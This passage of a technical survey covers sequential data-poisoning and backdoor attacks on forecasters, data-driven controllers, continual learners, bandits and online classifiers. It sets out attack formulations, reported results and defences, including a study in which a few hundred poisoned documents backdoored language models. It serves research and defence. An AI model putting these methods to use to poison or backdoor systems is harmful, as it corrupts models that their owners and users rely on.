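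An attacker without inside knowledge of the weights may be able to calculate them from repeated forecasts. In the example, someone who sees the three forecasts and knows that p = 2 and that Tuesday's value was 2 can write two equations for the two unknown weights: −1 = 0.4θ₁ + 2θ₂ and −0.74 = −θ₁ + 0.4θ₂. The only solution is the forecaster's actual weights.

### Changing the data behind the weights

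To fit the weights, the forecaster's owner cuts a long series into examples, each with p consecutive values as features and the next value as the label. A single value appears in several examples. With p = 2, changing the third quarter's profit changes the label of one example and a feature in each of the next two. In *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time*, Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues (2019) compute the gradient of the fitted weights through this cutting step and ordinary least squares, then use it to improve the attacker's changes iteratively. Earlier attacks on linear regression altered either the features or the labels, so they did not apply to this case.

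The paper's experiments used a forecaster with seven weights and a series of 100 values. The attacker wanted to move the weights to a target 1.294 away and could change the series by a vector of limited length. The paper reports an average loss of 0.393 with a limit of 0.25 and 0.294 with a limit of 2. It concludes that even the smallest limit let the attacker move the weights by about 0.9, but it gets this figure by subtracting the loss, which is half a squared distance, from the initial distance of 1.294. The reported losses correspond to remaining distances of about 0.89 and 0.77.

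The first 0.25 of budget therefore closed about 0.4 of the gap, and the next 1.75 closed only another 0.12. This is strange because a change of 0.25 is tiny compared with the series itself, which has a length of at least about 10. A run with no attack would have shown whether the small budget really had that much effect.

### Altering the environment step by step

In both attacks, the attacker sees the whole record before changing it. An attacker who must commit to each change before the next value arrives can do no better, and usually does worse. *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (Chen and Zhu, 2020) solves this sequential problem for a forecaster with fixed weights.

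Their attacker changes the environment itself, not just the record of it. The next value of the series is

xₜ₊₁ = a₀ + a₁xₜ + … + aₚxₜ₋ₚ₊₁ + uₜ + wₜ,

where uₜ is the attacker's push and wₜ is random noise with mean zero. The forecaster sees the true values and predicts with its own weights c₀, c₁, …, cₚ, which may differ from a₀, a₁, …, aₚ. A push in one step also affects later values, because the environment carries it forward.

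To write this as a control problem, collect everything that matters at time t into one vector:

sₜ = (1, xₜ, xₜ₋₁, …, xₜ₋ₚ₊₁).

The leading 1 in sₜ allows for constant terms. The environment follows sₜ₊₁ = Asₜ + B(uₜ + wₜ). The first row of A preserves the 1, the second row is (a₀, a₁, …, aₚ), and the other rows move each older value down one place. B has a 1 in its second entry and zeros elsewhere. The forecast for the next step is cᵀsₜ, where c = (c₀, c₁, …, cₚ). The forecast for k steps ahead is the second entry of Cᵏsₜ, where C is A with its second row replaced by cᵀ.

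Suppose the attacker wants each next-step forecast to be close to a chosen value rₜ. The expected cost is

E [ Σ (cᵀsₜ − rₜ)² + λ Σ uₜ² ],

with the first sum over t = 1, …, T − 1 and the second over t = 0, …, T − 1. An attacker who cares about longer forecasts adds their squared errors to the first sum. The method stays the same because every forecast is a linear function of the state.

### The linear quadratic regulator

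Linear dynamics with a quadratic cost make up the problem that control theorists call the linear quadratic regulator. Dynamic programming solves it exactly, because the least remaining cost is always a quadratic function of the state:

Vₜ(s) = sᵀPₜs + qₜᵀs + a constant.

At the end nothing remains to pay, so P_T and q_T are zero. Now suppose that P = Pₜ₊₁ and q = qₜ₊₁ are known. The attacker at time t minimises λu² plus the expected value of Vₜ₊₁ at the next state, As + B(u + w). The noise has mean zero and adds only a constant, so it doesn't affect the choice of u. The terms that contain u are

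(λ + BᵀPB)u² + (2BᵀPAs + Bᵀq)u.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the attack policy:

u = −(2BᵀPAs + Bᵀq) / (2(λ + BᵀPB)).

Putting this u back into the cost and collecting the terms in s gives the matrices for the step before:

Pₜ = ccᵀ + AᵀPA − AᵀPBBᵀPA / (λ + BᵀPB)

qₜ = −2rₜc + Aᵀq − AᵀPBBᵀq / (λ + BᵀPB)

The equation for Pₜ is the Riccati recursion. The attacker runs both equations backwards from T to 1 before the attack starts, stores the results, and then needs only one short calculation per step. The last push is always zero because it could only affect forecasts the attacker doesn't care about.

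One of Chen and Zhu's examples is small enough to work out by hand. The environment is xₜ₊₁ = 1 + 0.5xₜ + uₜ + wₜ, the forecaster predicts 0.9 + 0.6xₜ, and the attacker wants every next-step forecast to be 1. With their settings, λ is 0.09. The entry of P that multiplies x² starts at 0, then becomes 0.36, 0.378 and 0.3782, so it settles almost at once. Well before the end, the policy is approximately

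u = −0.75 − 0.40x.

Without an attack, the series settles around 2 and the forecast around 2.1. Under this policy, the forecast settles around 1.06, and the attacker has to push the series down by about 0.86 at every step. Excluding noise, the cost per step falls from 1.21 to 0.07.

### When looking one step ahead makes things worse

In that example, a greedy attacker would do almost as well, because the effects of changes to the environment fade quickly. Chen and Zhu compared the two attacks in an oscillating environment, using a forecaster that predicts 0.41xₜ − 0.29xₜ₋₁ − 0.68xₜ₋₂. The attacker wanted the forecasts to oscillate with half the amplitude. Over 50 runs, the average cost was 133.9 with no attack, 11.5 with the regulator and 1,492 with the greedy attack.

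The greedy attacker did eleven times worse than doing nothing because each push corrects one forecast and spoils the next two. The value that fixes the next forecast becomes an older value one step later, where it has a negative weight, so the attacker needs an even larger push to compensate. With the published settings, the greedy rule implies that the deviations grow by about 22% per step. This growth makes the attack unstable, whereas the greedy attack on the averaging learner was only too weak.

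For nonlinear environments, Chen and Zhu use model predictive control and solve each planning problem with the iterative linear quadratic regulator. This method linearizes the dynamics around a trial path, computes the best correction with the Riccati recursion, and repeats until the path stops changing. They set all future noise to zero when planning.

They tested it on a published model of quarterly growth in US output, which switches between four formulas depending on the last two quarters. The attacker wanted every forecast of the final quarter to show 1% growth. The attacker's average loss was 6.87 × 10⁻⁴ with no attack, 3.23 × 10⁻⁴ with the greedy attack and 3.03 × 10⁻⁴ with planning, only 6% lower than with the greedy attack.

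The planner made very large changes in this test. In one reported step, it added 5.9 percentage points to a quarter's growth, while the model's random shocks have standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.3 points. Forecasts several quarters ahead respond weakly to recent values. With this forecaster's weights, an extra point of growth in one quarter raises the forecast for five quarters later by only 0.04 points. An attacker who can change only values from the distant past of a stable series therefore has little influence on its forecasts.

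### Attacking without knowing the weights

An attacker that knows neither the environment nor the forecaster can estimate both from what it observes, which engineers call system identification. Chen and Zhu's attacker first watches without interfering. It then fits one linear model to the environment and another to the forecasts, plans with the regulator as if both were correct, makes one push, and updates its estimates. If it sees only next-step forecasts, it fits the forecaster by ordinary least squares.

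In the test, the environment was nonlinear and the attacker watched for 17 steps before acting. Its average cost over 100 runs was 4.20, compared with 1.43 for an attacker that waited equally long but knew both models. In the plotted run, most of the difference came from a few erratic steps soon after the attack began, when the attack would also be easiest to notice. From about step 25, the forecasts stayed near the target.

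### Deep forecasters

Attacks on deep forecasters, which replace the weighted sum with a neural network, also target either the inputs or the training data. *INTARG* (2026) perturbs the inputs at selected times. The regulator, by contrast, alters almost every step, because a quadratic cost penalizes one large change more than many small ones. Timing becomes important when the attacker can act only a few times.

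*BadTime* (2025) concerns backdoors, which an attacker plants in the training data and later activates with a trigger in the input. Work on delayed triggers in 2026 and a defence published in November 2026 also deal with backdoors. The attacker generally needs access twice, first to the training data and later to the recent values, where the trigger has to appear. This is one-shot poisoning followed by an attack on the inputs, so the attacker does not steer the model while it trains.

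### Controllers that plan from recorded data

A wrong forecast does harm only if someone acts on it, but a controller acts on its predictions automatically. Data-driven predictive control plans without a model of the system. It stores many short recordings of past inputs and outputs, and searches for weighted combinations of them that begin with the latest measurements. The rest of each combination is a prediction, and the controller picks the combination whose prediction best meets its control objective. Willems' fundamental lemma justifies this method for linear systems by showing that every possible trajectory is a combination of the recorded ones if the recorded inputs varied enough.

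Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Online Poisoning Attacks Against Data-Driven Predictive Control*, leave the recordings alone and alter the latest output measurements. The attacker wants the controller to choose certain inputs, and may add an error p whose length is at most a fraction ρ of the length of the measurements y. Each candidate p leads to a different optimal plan, so the exact problem has two levels, like one-shot poisoning. Yu and colleagues instead differentiate the conditions that the optimal plan satisfies. This gives a vector v such that a small error changes the attacker's cost by about vᵀp, and the best error within the limit is then

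p = −ρ‖y‖ v/‖v‖.

The attack was tested on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that was supposed to fly in a circle. It increased the tracking error more than ten times as much as random errors of the same size did. A simulated pair of masses on springs was less sensitive.

Much of that factor probably comes from the number of dimensions. The drone's controller reads six measurements of each of six outputs, so the error has 36 components, and a random error typically has only about a sixth of its length in the most damaging direction. Random errors also partly cancel over time. The comparison shows that tests with random noise greatly underestimate a deliberate attack, but it is weaker evidence about the value of planning, since the attack targets only the controller's current plan. The attacker also knows all the controller's settings and recordings.

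### Poisoning the recordings

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) attack the stored data from which an engineer designs a controller. The true system is x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), and the engineer, who doesn't know A or B, looks for a feedback rule u = Kx that stabilizes the system. The attacker, who doesn't know A or B either, replaces each recorded next state x(k+1) with x(k+1) + δx(k), which makes the data look as if they came from a system with A + δI in place of A.

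With δ = −2, the one-state system x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u(k) appears in the poisoned data as x(k+1) = −1.1x(k) + u(k). The engineer might choose u(k) = 1.1x(k), which would bring the apparent system to zero in one step. In the real system, the same rule gives x(k+1) = 2x(k), so every deviation doubles at each step.

The paper proves that this works for every K when |δ| is at least 2. A linear system is stable if all its eigenvalues, the factors by which it multiplies deviations in particular directions, have a size below 1. The real eigenvalues are the apparent ones minus δ. Subtracting a number of size 2 or more from an apparent eigenvalue of size below 1 always gives a real eigenvalue of size above 1.

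If |δ| is below 2, some rules stabilise both the apparent and the real system, so the attack can fail, but it may still succeed against a particular engineer. For example, an engineer who always brings the apparent system to zero in one step gives the real system eigenvalues of −δ, and so fails to stabilise it once |δ| reaches 1.

Changing only the next states works when the data is stored as separate before-and-after pairs. In a continuous recording, each state ends one step and begins another, so every change must carry forward into later states. Digge and colleagues give an algorithm that makes these changes by combining recorded data, again without knowing A or B. It produces exactly the recording that a system with A + δI would have produced from the same inputs.

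In their simulation of a chemical reactor, the changes to the recording grew exponentially over 15 steps, so a check for physically plausible values might catch this attack, which they describe as hard to detect. An engineer would probably also know whether the system drifts slowly or changes sign at every step, as the poisoned one does in the example.

### What a defender can prove

Without such outside knowledge, detection cannot be certain. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) assumes that the stored inputs and some of the stored outputs are protected, and that an attacker can change the other outputs in any way. Suppose an unprotected sensor recorded a series y₁ and another sensor recorded y₂. These records could be genuine, or they could come from a different system in which the unprotected sensor measured y₁ + y₂ and an attacker subtracted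 y₂. The data are identical in both cases, so any detector gives the same answer, even if we know that the attacker corrupted at most one sensor.

For the same reason, unprotected recordings cannot improve a controller's worst-case performance. Any mismatch between these recordings and a candidate system could be due to an attack, so the recordings cannot rule out a system that fits the protected data. The data also cannot guarantee that an unprotected output will stay within a safety limit. These results hold for attacks of any size and shape. Attacks can be detected under further assumptions, for example that a long enough part of the recording is clean.

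Shinohara and colleagues turn this into a controller called Secure DeePC. It starts by using only the protected recordings, and adds small random signals to its inputs while collecting new measurements from all the sensors. Once its inputs have varied enough, it learns a linear rule that predicts the unprotected outputs from recent inputs and protected outputs. It applies this rule to the old recordings to recover the true values of the unprotected outputs, then plans with all the outputs.

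With m inputs and a window of L past steps, the inputs have varied enough after at most 2(m + 1)L − 1 steps, with probability 1. For one input and L = 4, that is 15 steps. Until then, the controller cannot enforce limits on the unprotected outputs. Afterwards, it performs as well as a predictive controller that knows the exact model. The proof requires a linear system without noise, a window at least as long as the number of state variables, and protected outputs that suffice to determine the state.

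The proof also requires the new measurements to be clean, but the attacker in Yu and colleagues' work alters them. False measurements during the learning phase would produce a false rule, which the controller would use to "repair" its recordings. Shinohara and colleagues leave attacks on both the recordings and the live measurements to future work.

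## Making a continual learner forget a chosen task

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, such as telling 0s from 1s and then 2s from 3s, when most or all of the data from earlier tasks are gone. In ordinary training, each new task changes weights that the old tasks rely on, and accuracy on the old tasks can fall to zero. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Because it happens without an attack, an attacker who wants to erase a skill only has to defeat the protections against forgetting.

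### Three protections and their weak points

One protection is a penalty on changing important weights. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), trains on a new task by minimising

loss on the new task + λ Σ Iᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θ* holds the old weights. The importance Iᵢ is the squared derivative of the old loss with respect to weight i.

For a single weight, suppose the new task's loss is (h/2)(θ − m)². The minimum is then at

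θ = (1 − a)θ* + am, with a = h/(h + 2λI).

This is the averaging learner again, with a separate learning rate for each weight. If h = 1 and 2λI = 9, one poisoned task moves the weight a tenth of the way to m. If the importance stays the same, seven such tasks in a row move it just over halfway. The penalty slows an attacker but does not stop one, and it also protects whatever the model learned last, including poison.

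The main alternative is replay, in which the learner keeps a small buffer of old examples and mixes them into later training. An attacker can try to get poison into the buffer or interfere with the choice of examples to replay. If the learner cannot store old data, it can train a generator to imitate it, and the attacker can poison the generator instead.

### Planting a false memory

Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, attacked EWC with a backdoor. Their attacker has no access to the model's parameters but can add mislabelled images to later tasks, equal to 1% of the training data. Each added image has a 3×3 grey square in one corner. Ordinary training on these images teaches the model to connect the square with the wrong label, so the attacker doesn't need to optimise anything. The attacker then puts the same square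 on test images from Task 1.

Both test sequences used handwritten digits (MNIST). In one, each of five tasks scrambled the pixels differently, and in the other, each task was to tell two digits apart. With the square on half of the Task 1 test images, accuracy on that task was:

| Poisoned tasks | Scrambled digits | Digit pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no squares | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| Tasks 2 to 5 | 68.6% | 76.1% |
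| Task 5 only | 91.4% | 75.1% |

For the digit pairs, these figures imply an accuracy of about 54% on images with the square, which is close to guessing. On images without it, accuracy never fell below 96%, so the model had not forgotten Task 1 in the usual sense. The attacker needs access to the test images as well as the training data.

Umer and colleagues argue that EWC makes the attack worse because it preserves the false association. Their experiments do not test this, since every scenario poisons the last task, so no clean task follows. *Amnesia* (Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) cites backdoors from 2025 that persist across later tasks. *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger* (Umer and Polikar, 2022) extends the attack to generative replay and colour images, with a trigger too faint for people to see.

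### Undoing an old task through a new one

A more direct attack is to take examples from the old task, give them wrong labels and slip them into a later task. This works well but is conspicuous. Liu and Ditzler (2023), in *PACOL*, get a similar effect from the new task's own images, with their correct labels. The attacker changes the pixels slightly so that the images push the weights in the same direction as the mislabelled old examples would:

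minimise over x′ the distance between ∇ℓ(θ; x′, y_new) and ∇ℓ(θ; x_old, y_wrong).

The attacker may change each pixel by at most 10% of the brightness range, or about 6% in the tests on generative replay. The attacker alternates between improving the poison and training a copy of the model on it, so that the poison works at several stages of training.

The strongest version of this attacker knows the model's weights and the data of both tasks, but not the importance weights or the generator. The weakest doesn't even know the architecture and trains a stand-in model on other examples of the old task. The attack targeted Task 1 and placed the poison in Tasks 4 and 5. With 5% poison, accuracy on Task 1 was:

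| Learner and data | No attack | PACOL, known model | PACOL, unknown model | Mislabelled old examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, rotated digits | 63.2% | 55.7% | 59.6% | 33.0% |
| Synaptic intelligence (another penalty), rotated digits | 54.5% | 42.4% | 47.0% | 21.4% |
| Generative replay, rotated digits | 93.3% | 83.4% | 87.0% | 16.5% |
| Generative replay, digit pairs | 87.1% | 65.7% | 63.7% | 4.3% |
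| Generative replay, house-number pairs | 71.0% | 59.8% | 58.8% | 14.7% |

The mislabelled examples taught the model the reverse of Task 1 rather than making it forget the task, since its accuracy was 4.3% on a two-way choice where guessing would give 50%. PACOL's effect was much smaller, and it almost disappeared on CIFAR-10 images, where 3% poison lowered accuracy from 78.3% to 76.3%. Knowing the exact model helped the attack on the rotated digits but not on the other two data sets in the table.

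Liu and Ditzler also tested four outlier filters, each of which could discard 5% of the data, on datasets with 1% poison. On digits, a filter that removes the images furthest from their class average caught 98% of the mislabelled images but only 8% of PACOL's. Discarding images at random would have caught 5%. On CIFAR-10, a one-class support vector machine using a network's internal features caught 58% of PACOL's images and 53% of the mislabelled ones. These figures measure the share of poison removed, not how accurate a model trained on the remaining data would be.

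### Causing forgetting without the old data

PACOL's attacker needs examples of the old task. The attacker in *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2024) has only the current model and the data for the next task, and doesn't know which protection the learner uses.

The attacker first reconstructs substitutes for the old data. Starting from arbitrary images, it adjusts the pixels until the model assigns each image to a chosen old class. Extra terms keep the images smooth and match them to statistics stored in the network. The attacker then looks for noise δ to add to the new task's images:

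maximise over δ the loss of θ′(δ) on the reconstructed old examples,

where θ′(δ) is the model after training on the noisy images. This is the "reckless" attack. A "cautious" attacker also subtracts the loss on clean images from the new task, so that the model still seems to learn it. Computing θ′ exactly would require differentiating through the whole training run, so the attack simulates a single gradient step.

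The table shows results for CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with noise of up to 30% of the brightness range added to every image of the last task. The first number is the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the nine earlier tasks since the model learned each of them. The second is the accuracy on the last task. ANCL and RWALK are other penalty methods.

| Noise | EWC | ANCL | RWALK |
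|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5.2, 68.3% | −0.1, 81.5% | −6.0, 70.1% |
| Random | −12.2, 57.5% | −3.6, 68.5% | −25.5, 48.8% |
| Cautious | −24.7, 42.2% | −6.2, 53.8% | −32.5, 47.0% |
| Reckless | −29.1, 25.5% | −30.4, 44.3% | −21.6, 53.5% |

The optimised noise usually did far more harm than random noise, but in the reckless attack on RWALK it did less. Even the cautious attack lowered performance on the new task by 23 to 28 points, which a victim would probably notice if they checked that task. With a noise limit of 10%, the cautious attack on EWC caused 9.5 points of forgetting, compared with 5.2 for clean data.

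Keeping the old data secret offered almost no protection. Against EWC, the reconstructed images caused 28.8 points of forgetting, compared with 28.2 for the real ones. But the attacker needs the model's weights. A stronger penalty reduced the forgetting only slightly and made the learner much worse overall.

The published objective sums the loss over all old tasks. To target one task, an attacker could include only that task's loss and add a term to preserve the others, but Abbasi and colleagues report results only for the old tasks together.

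### Poisoning the generator

Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023), in *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, designed an attack whose harm appears only after the learner has started training on later tasks. The learner trains a separate generator for each task, so the attacker has one chance to poison each generator. The attacker can change the current task's data but cannot see the learner's weights or the replayed images, so it trains its own substitute classifier and generator.

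The attacker gives a quarter of the images a wrong label and a trigger that a small network computes for each image. Another 15% keep the right label but get a trigger made for a different image, which teaches the classifier to respond to a trigger only on the image it was made for. The attacker trains the trigger network to minimise the classifier's loss on this mixture, plus a term that penalises similar triggers on different images.

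The classifier then makes mistakes only on images with triggers, so it appears to work normally on the current task. The generator learns the wrong labels but mostly fails to reproduce the triggers. When the next task starts, the learner trains on generated images of the old task that have wrong labels and no triggers. In one test, triggers appeared in only 40% of the generated images even when 90% of the training images had them, although the generator reproduced a fixed white square almost every time.

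With wrong labels on 25% of the images, accuracy on pairs of digits was close to 100% while a task was current and fell to around 25% afterwards. With wrong labels on 5%, accuracy on old tasks stayed above 70%. But in another test with 5%, where the stand-in classifier had a different architecture from the real one, accuracy on old tasks fell from 90% to 35%. A stand-in that matches the real classifier less closely should do less damage, so the effect at low poison rates is uncertain. On CIFAR-10 with the full amount of poison, accuracy on old tasks fell to zero, as it did without replay.

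An outlier filter on the replayed images helped a little, but accuracy on old digit tasks stayed below 50% at all three filter strengths. A simpler defence, which might work better, is to have the learner's previous classifier label the replayed images. The generator here produces an image for a given label, so the wrong labels carry over into the replayed data. The previous classifier was accurate on images without triggers, so relabelling with it should remove much of the harm. Neither of the two defences that Kang and colleagues consider does this.

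### Choosing what the learner replays

The attacker in *Amnesia* is an insider who changes no data at all and controls only which stored examples the learner replays. Let p be the mix of classes in a replay batch, p₀ the normal mix and u_c the recent average loss on class c. The attacker solves

maximise Σ u_c p_c, subject to D(p, p₀) ≤ δ,

where D measures how far the mix departs from normal, so that a routine audit raises no alarm. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the solution multiplies each normal share by e^(αu_c) and rescales, with α as large as the limit allows.

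This version of the attack reduced the final accuracy of plain experience replay, averaged over all tasks, from 50.4% to 29.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 35.2% to 20.3% on CIFAR-100. The published audit figures are hard to reconcile with so much damage. A batch contains 50 stored examples under the standard settings. On CIFAR-10, the divergence reported for 95% of the batches would allow only one or two of those examples to be moved to another class. On CIFAR-100, 50 examples cannot cover 100 classes, so late in training no batch could meet the divergence limit if the buffer was roughly balanced.

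If the accuracy figures are right, most of the damage probably comes from how the attack chooses examples within each class, favouring those with the highest loss. An audit of the class mix would not detect this, so a defender should also count how often the learner replays each stored example.

### How far these attacks are control problems

Besides its model weights, a continual learner's state includes the importance weights, the buffer or the generator. A poisoned task can change any of these in ways that matter only later. The attack on generative replay depends on this delay, because the poison stays in the generator until it affects later training.

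None of these attacks plans over several tasks. BrainWash looks one gradient step ahead, PACOL matches gradients, and the replay attack maximises the harm of the current batch, although it also tracks its exposure over the last ten. Kang and colleagues explain that planning is hard because the attacker must act before the later tasks exist. They also point out that the forecasts of Zhang and colleagues assume a fixed data distribution, which continual learning does not have.

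An attacker who plans ahead might use one task to make certain weights look unimportant and the next to change them. The attackers in PACOL and BrainWash do not use the importance weights, so these results may understate what one who plans ahead could do. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) notes that existing attacks on continual learners all try to cause forgetting. An attacker could also try to stop the model from learning new tasks.

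All of these experiments used image classifiers. Abbasi and colleagues warn that language models that keep training on new web data could be vulnerable, but they did not test any. The closest evidence is from Sanderson and colleagues, who studied staged training and found that clean training in the second stage almost erased a backdoor from the first, so forgetting can also work against the attacker.

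### Checking each task against the one before

Hu and Duan propose a defence for learners that face poison in only a few tasks. If the model changes a lot during one task, that task may be poisoned, or it may be clean and correcting the effect of earlier poison. The defender cannot tell which from the size of the change alone.

Their solution is to combine the last two moves so that the earlier history cancels. For the single weight above, with the same a in both tasks,

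(θₜ − θₜ₋₁) − (1 − a)(θₜ₋₁ − θₜ₋₂) = a(mₜ − mₜ₋₁).

The right-hand side depends only on what the last two tasks require. The full method does the same with matrices. If the result is much larger than its recent average, the learner discards both of the last two updates, because the result doesn't identify which task was poisoned. Each detected attack can therefore also make the learner discard the update from a clean task.

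For linear regression with poisoned labels, Hu and Duan prove that the expected squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to K²/T when K of T tasks are poisoned. They then split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 100 tasks each and poisoned ten. The check flagged every poisoned task, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked learner. Without the check, iCaRL did better than EWC because it replays stored examples, which were clean.

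The order reversed when the attacker added limited noise that averaged to zero to the tasks throughout training, and iCaRL did much worse than the penalty methods. Discarding the affected tasks would leave almost nothing to train on, so Hu and Duan instead adjust the penalty for the worst noise the attacker could add. This reduced the loss of accuracy.

The check can miss an attacker who shifts every task by the same amount, because mₜ − mₜ₋₁ then differs from its value without an attack only when the poisoning starts. An attacker who increases the shift gradually can avoid that initial jump too. The proof also assumes that all tasks share the same true weights. When they don't, m changes even without an attack, so the defender has to set the alarm threshold high enough that those changes don't trigger it.

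## Cost and visibility compared with one-shot poisoning

An attacker who increases the shift slowly to get past Hu and Duan's check needs longer access and has to alter more examples. Whether a sequential attack takes less effort or is harder to notice than a one-shot attack depends on the learner, how long the harm has to last, and what the defender monitors. Neither kind of attack has done better in every setting researchers have tested.

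### The price of the same shift

Suppose clean examples have a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker wants to raise a learner's estimate of their average by 0.25. The stream learner is the averaging learner with η = 0.01. Once it has settled, its estimate is as accurate as the plain average of 199 examples, so a fair comparison for one-shot poisoning is a learner that averages a fixed training set of that size.

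The one-shot attacker has to add 199 × 0.25, or about 50, in total, however it divides this amount among the examples. For the stream learner, let uₜ be the amount added to example t and sₜ the resulting shift in the estimate, starting from zero. Then sₜ₊₁ = 0.99sₜ + 0.01uₜ, and adding this up over T steps gives

Σ uₜ = 100 s_T + Σ sₜ, with both sums over t = 0, …, T − 1.

The first term on the right is the effort needed to move the estimate, and the second is the effort needed to hold it there while clean data pull it back.

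| | One-shot, spread evenly | Sequential, one jump | Sequential, at most 0.5 per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples changed | 199 | 1 | 69 |
| Total change | 50 | 25 | 34.5 |
| Largest single change | 0.25 | 25 | 0.5 |
| Time to complete the shift | Done before training | 1 example | 69 examples |
| Price of keeping the shift | None until the learner retrains | 0.25 per example | 0.25 per example |

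The jump costs half as much as the one-shot attack, but an example 25 standard deviations from the average is easy to spot. If the attacker also has to hold the shift, the total cost reaches that of the one-shot attack after another 100 examples and keeps rising.

To bring the estimate to an exact value, the one-shot attacker has to know the sum of the training set, while the sequential attacker needs to know only the current estimate.

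Computation is negligible here, but not for larger learners. In 2019, Wang and colleagues judged that existing attacks on every model along a stream either were too slow for long streams with many features or needed the entire clean stream. One-shot attacks can also take a lot of computation, since Engstrom and colleagues retrain the whole model each time they improve the poison.

### Which comparisons are fair

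A fair comparison gives the one-shot and sequential attackers the same learner, data, budget and power over each example. Only the timing differs, so the sequential attacker gets feedback but cannot see future data. Few published comparisons meet this standard. Wang and Chaudhuri gave their attackers equal budgets, but only the stream attackers computed gradients for the real learner.

*Poisoning Learned Index Structures* (Jue, 2026) compared one-shot and sequential attacks on ALEX, a database index that uses small models to predict where each key is stored. Adding up to 20% malicious keys before the index was built slowed lookups by at most 3%, while adding keys in batches afterwards made lookups up to 2.8 times slower. The later insertions forced the index to keep splitting and expanding its storage, which the earlier ones did not. The data sets also differed in size, with up to 100,000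 keys in the first test and up to a million in the second. Feedback doesn't explain the gap, because an attacker who inserted random keys without observing anything often did as much damage by the end as one who could see inside the index.

The one-shot attacker did better in *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026). The learner is a bandit that starts from a log of past ratings. Before deployment, the attacker adds fake ratings to this log to make the bandit choose one target option in every later round. If the target's true average reward is well above the minimum, the number of fake ratings grows in proportion to K log T for K options and T rounds, as it does for comparable attacks during the run. If the target's true average reward is close to the minimum, the number grows as T^(2/3) (K log T)^(1/3).

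For a film-rating test with ten options and a million rounds, the one-shot attack's formulas give about 125,000 fake ratings. A step-by-step attack that lowered the rewards of the other films had to intervene in nearly half of the million rounds, and in each of those rounds the bandit still chose one of the other films. But the one-shot attacker could also invent top ratings for the target film, which made up about two thirds of its fake ratings. The step-by-step attacker could not, so the two attacks differed in access as well as timing.

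Clean data do not always dilute poison as they do in an average. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents taught language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Shifting an average by the same amount would have taken 20 times as much poison. Training on clean text without the trigger probably does little to make a model unlearn its response to the trigger.

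Timing still mattered in Souly and colleagues' smaller experiments. The attack needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them. They tentatively attribute this to the smaller number of training steps on poison. Later clean training also slowly weakened the backdoor.

A general result limits how much an attacker can gain by seeing the data first. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, compare an attacker who sees the whole sample before altering it with one who must commit before the sample is drawn. If an algorithm withstands the second attacker with n examples, it also withstands the first when the learner collects a larger sample and runs the algorithm on a random part of it. A sample size proportional to n⁴, times a logarithmic factor, is enough, though n⁴ is already 100 million for n = 100. The adaptive attacker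 in this result sees the sample but does not watch the learner train. Random subsampling would also work against an attacker who sees only the data so far, but the learner would have to wait for the whole sample before training.

### Preparing a model for one bad batch

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, designed a sequential attack whose damage appears all at once. One training step on a batch S changes the loss on validation data by approximately

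−β ∇L(validation)ᵀ ∇L(S),

where β is the learning rate. The product of the two gradients is normally positive, so the loss falls. The attacker spends many batches moving the model to a point where the product is strongly negative for one later batch, the trigger. Training on the trigger then raises the loss, even if the trigger itself is clean.

Each altered batch has to push the product down while keeping its gradient similar to the clean batch's, so that accuracy stays normal. A weight λ balances the two aims.

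In the online-learning test, a ResNet-18 image classifier first trained on clean CIFAR-10 images for 40 epochs and reached 83.4% accuracy. The attacker could see the model and slightly alter every image in each batch of 100. It stopped preparing the model for the trigger if accuracy fell below a set level, such as 80%. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after one training step on the trigger.

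| Trigger batch | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | +0.7 | −4.0 |
| Pixels changed by up to 3% of the brightness range | −1.3 | −5.3 |
| Up to 6% | −2.5 | −8.9 |
| Up to 10% | −2.9 | −11.0 |

Some runs did slightly better, with losses of up to 12 points, but they also raised the optimiser's momentum from 0.9 to 1.1. Momentum is a setting of the learner, so an attacker who can only alter data can't change it.

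The paper's best-known result, a drop in accuracy from 82.1% to 27.7% in one step, comes from its federated-learning experiments. The attacker altered the gradients sent to the server instead of the images, and prepared the model for 1,000 steps beforehand. The server limited gradients to a length of 10 in that run. With a limit of 1, accuracy after the trigger was 69.5%, though such limits also slow ordinary learning.

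The preparation can alter every image in hundreds of batches, with 100 rounds of optimisation per batch. Altering only a tenth of each batch roughly halved the damage, from 12.0 to 6.2 points. The attacker must also know or control the trigger batch from the start. By comparison, Engstrom and colleagues' one-shot attack lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by 14 points by changing 1,000 images, and the damage remained at the end of training. Pang and colleagues measure the drop after a single step, so their results don't show how quickly clean batches would repair the model.

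The attack is hard to detect by monitoring accuracy, which was usually only two or three points below its starting value before the trigger arrived. The altered images also looked more normal on four anomaly scores than those from an ordinary poisoning attack. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) explains that the attack avoids conspicuous changes by spreading its effect over many states of the model. All four scores are computed one image at a time, so they cannot combine weak evidence from many images.

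### Testing each example or the running total

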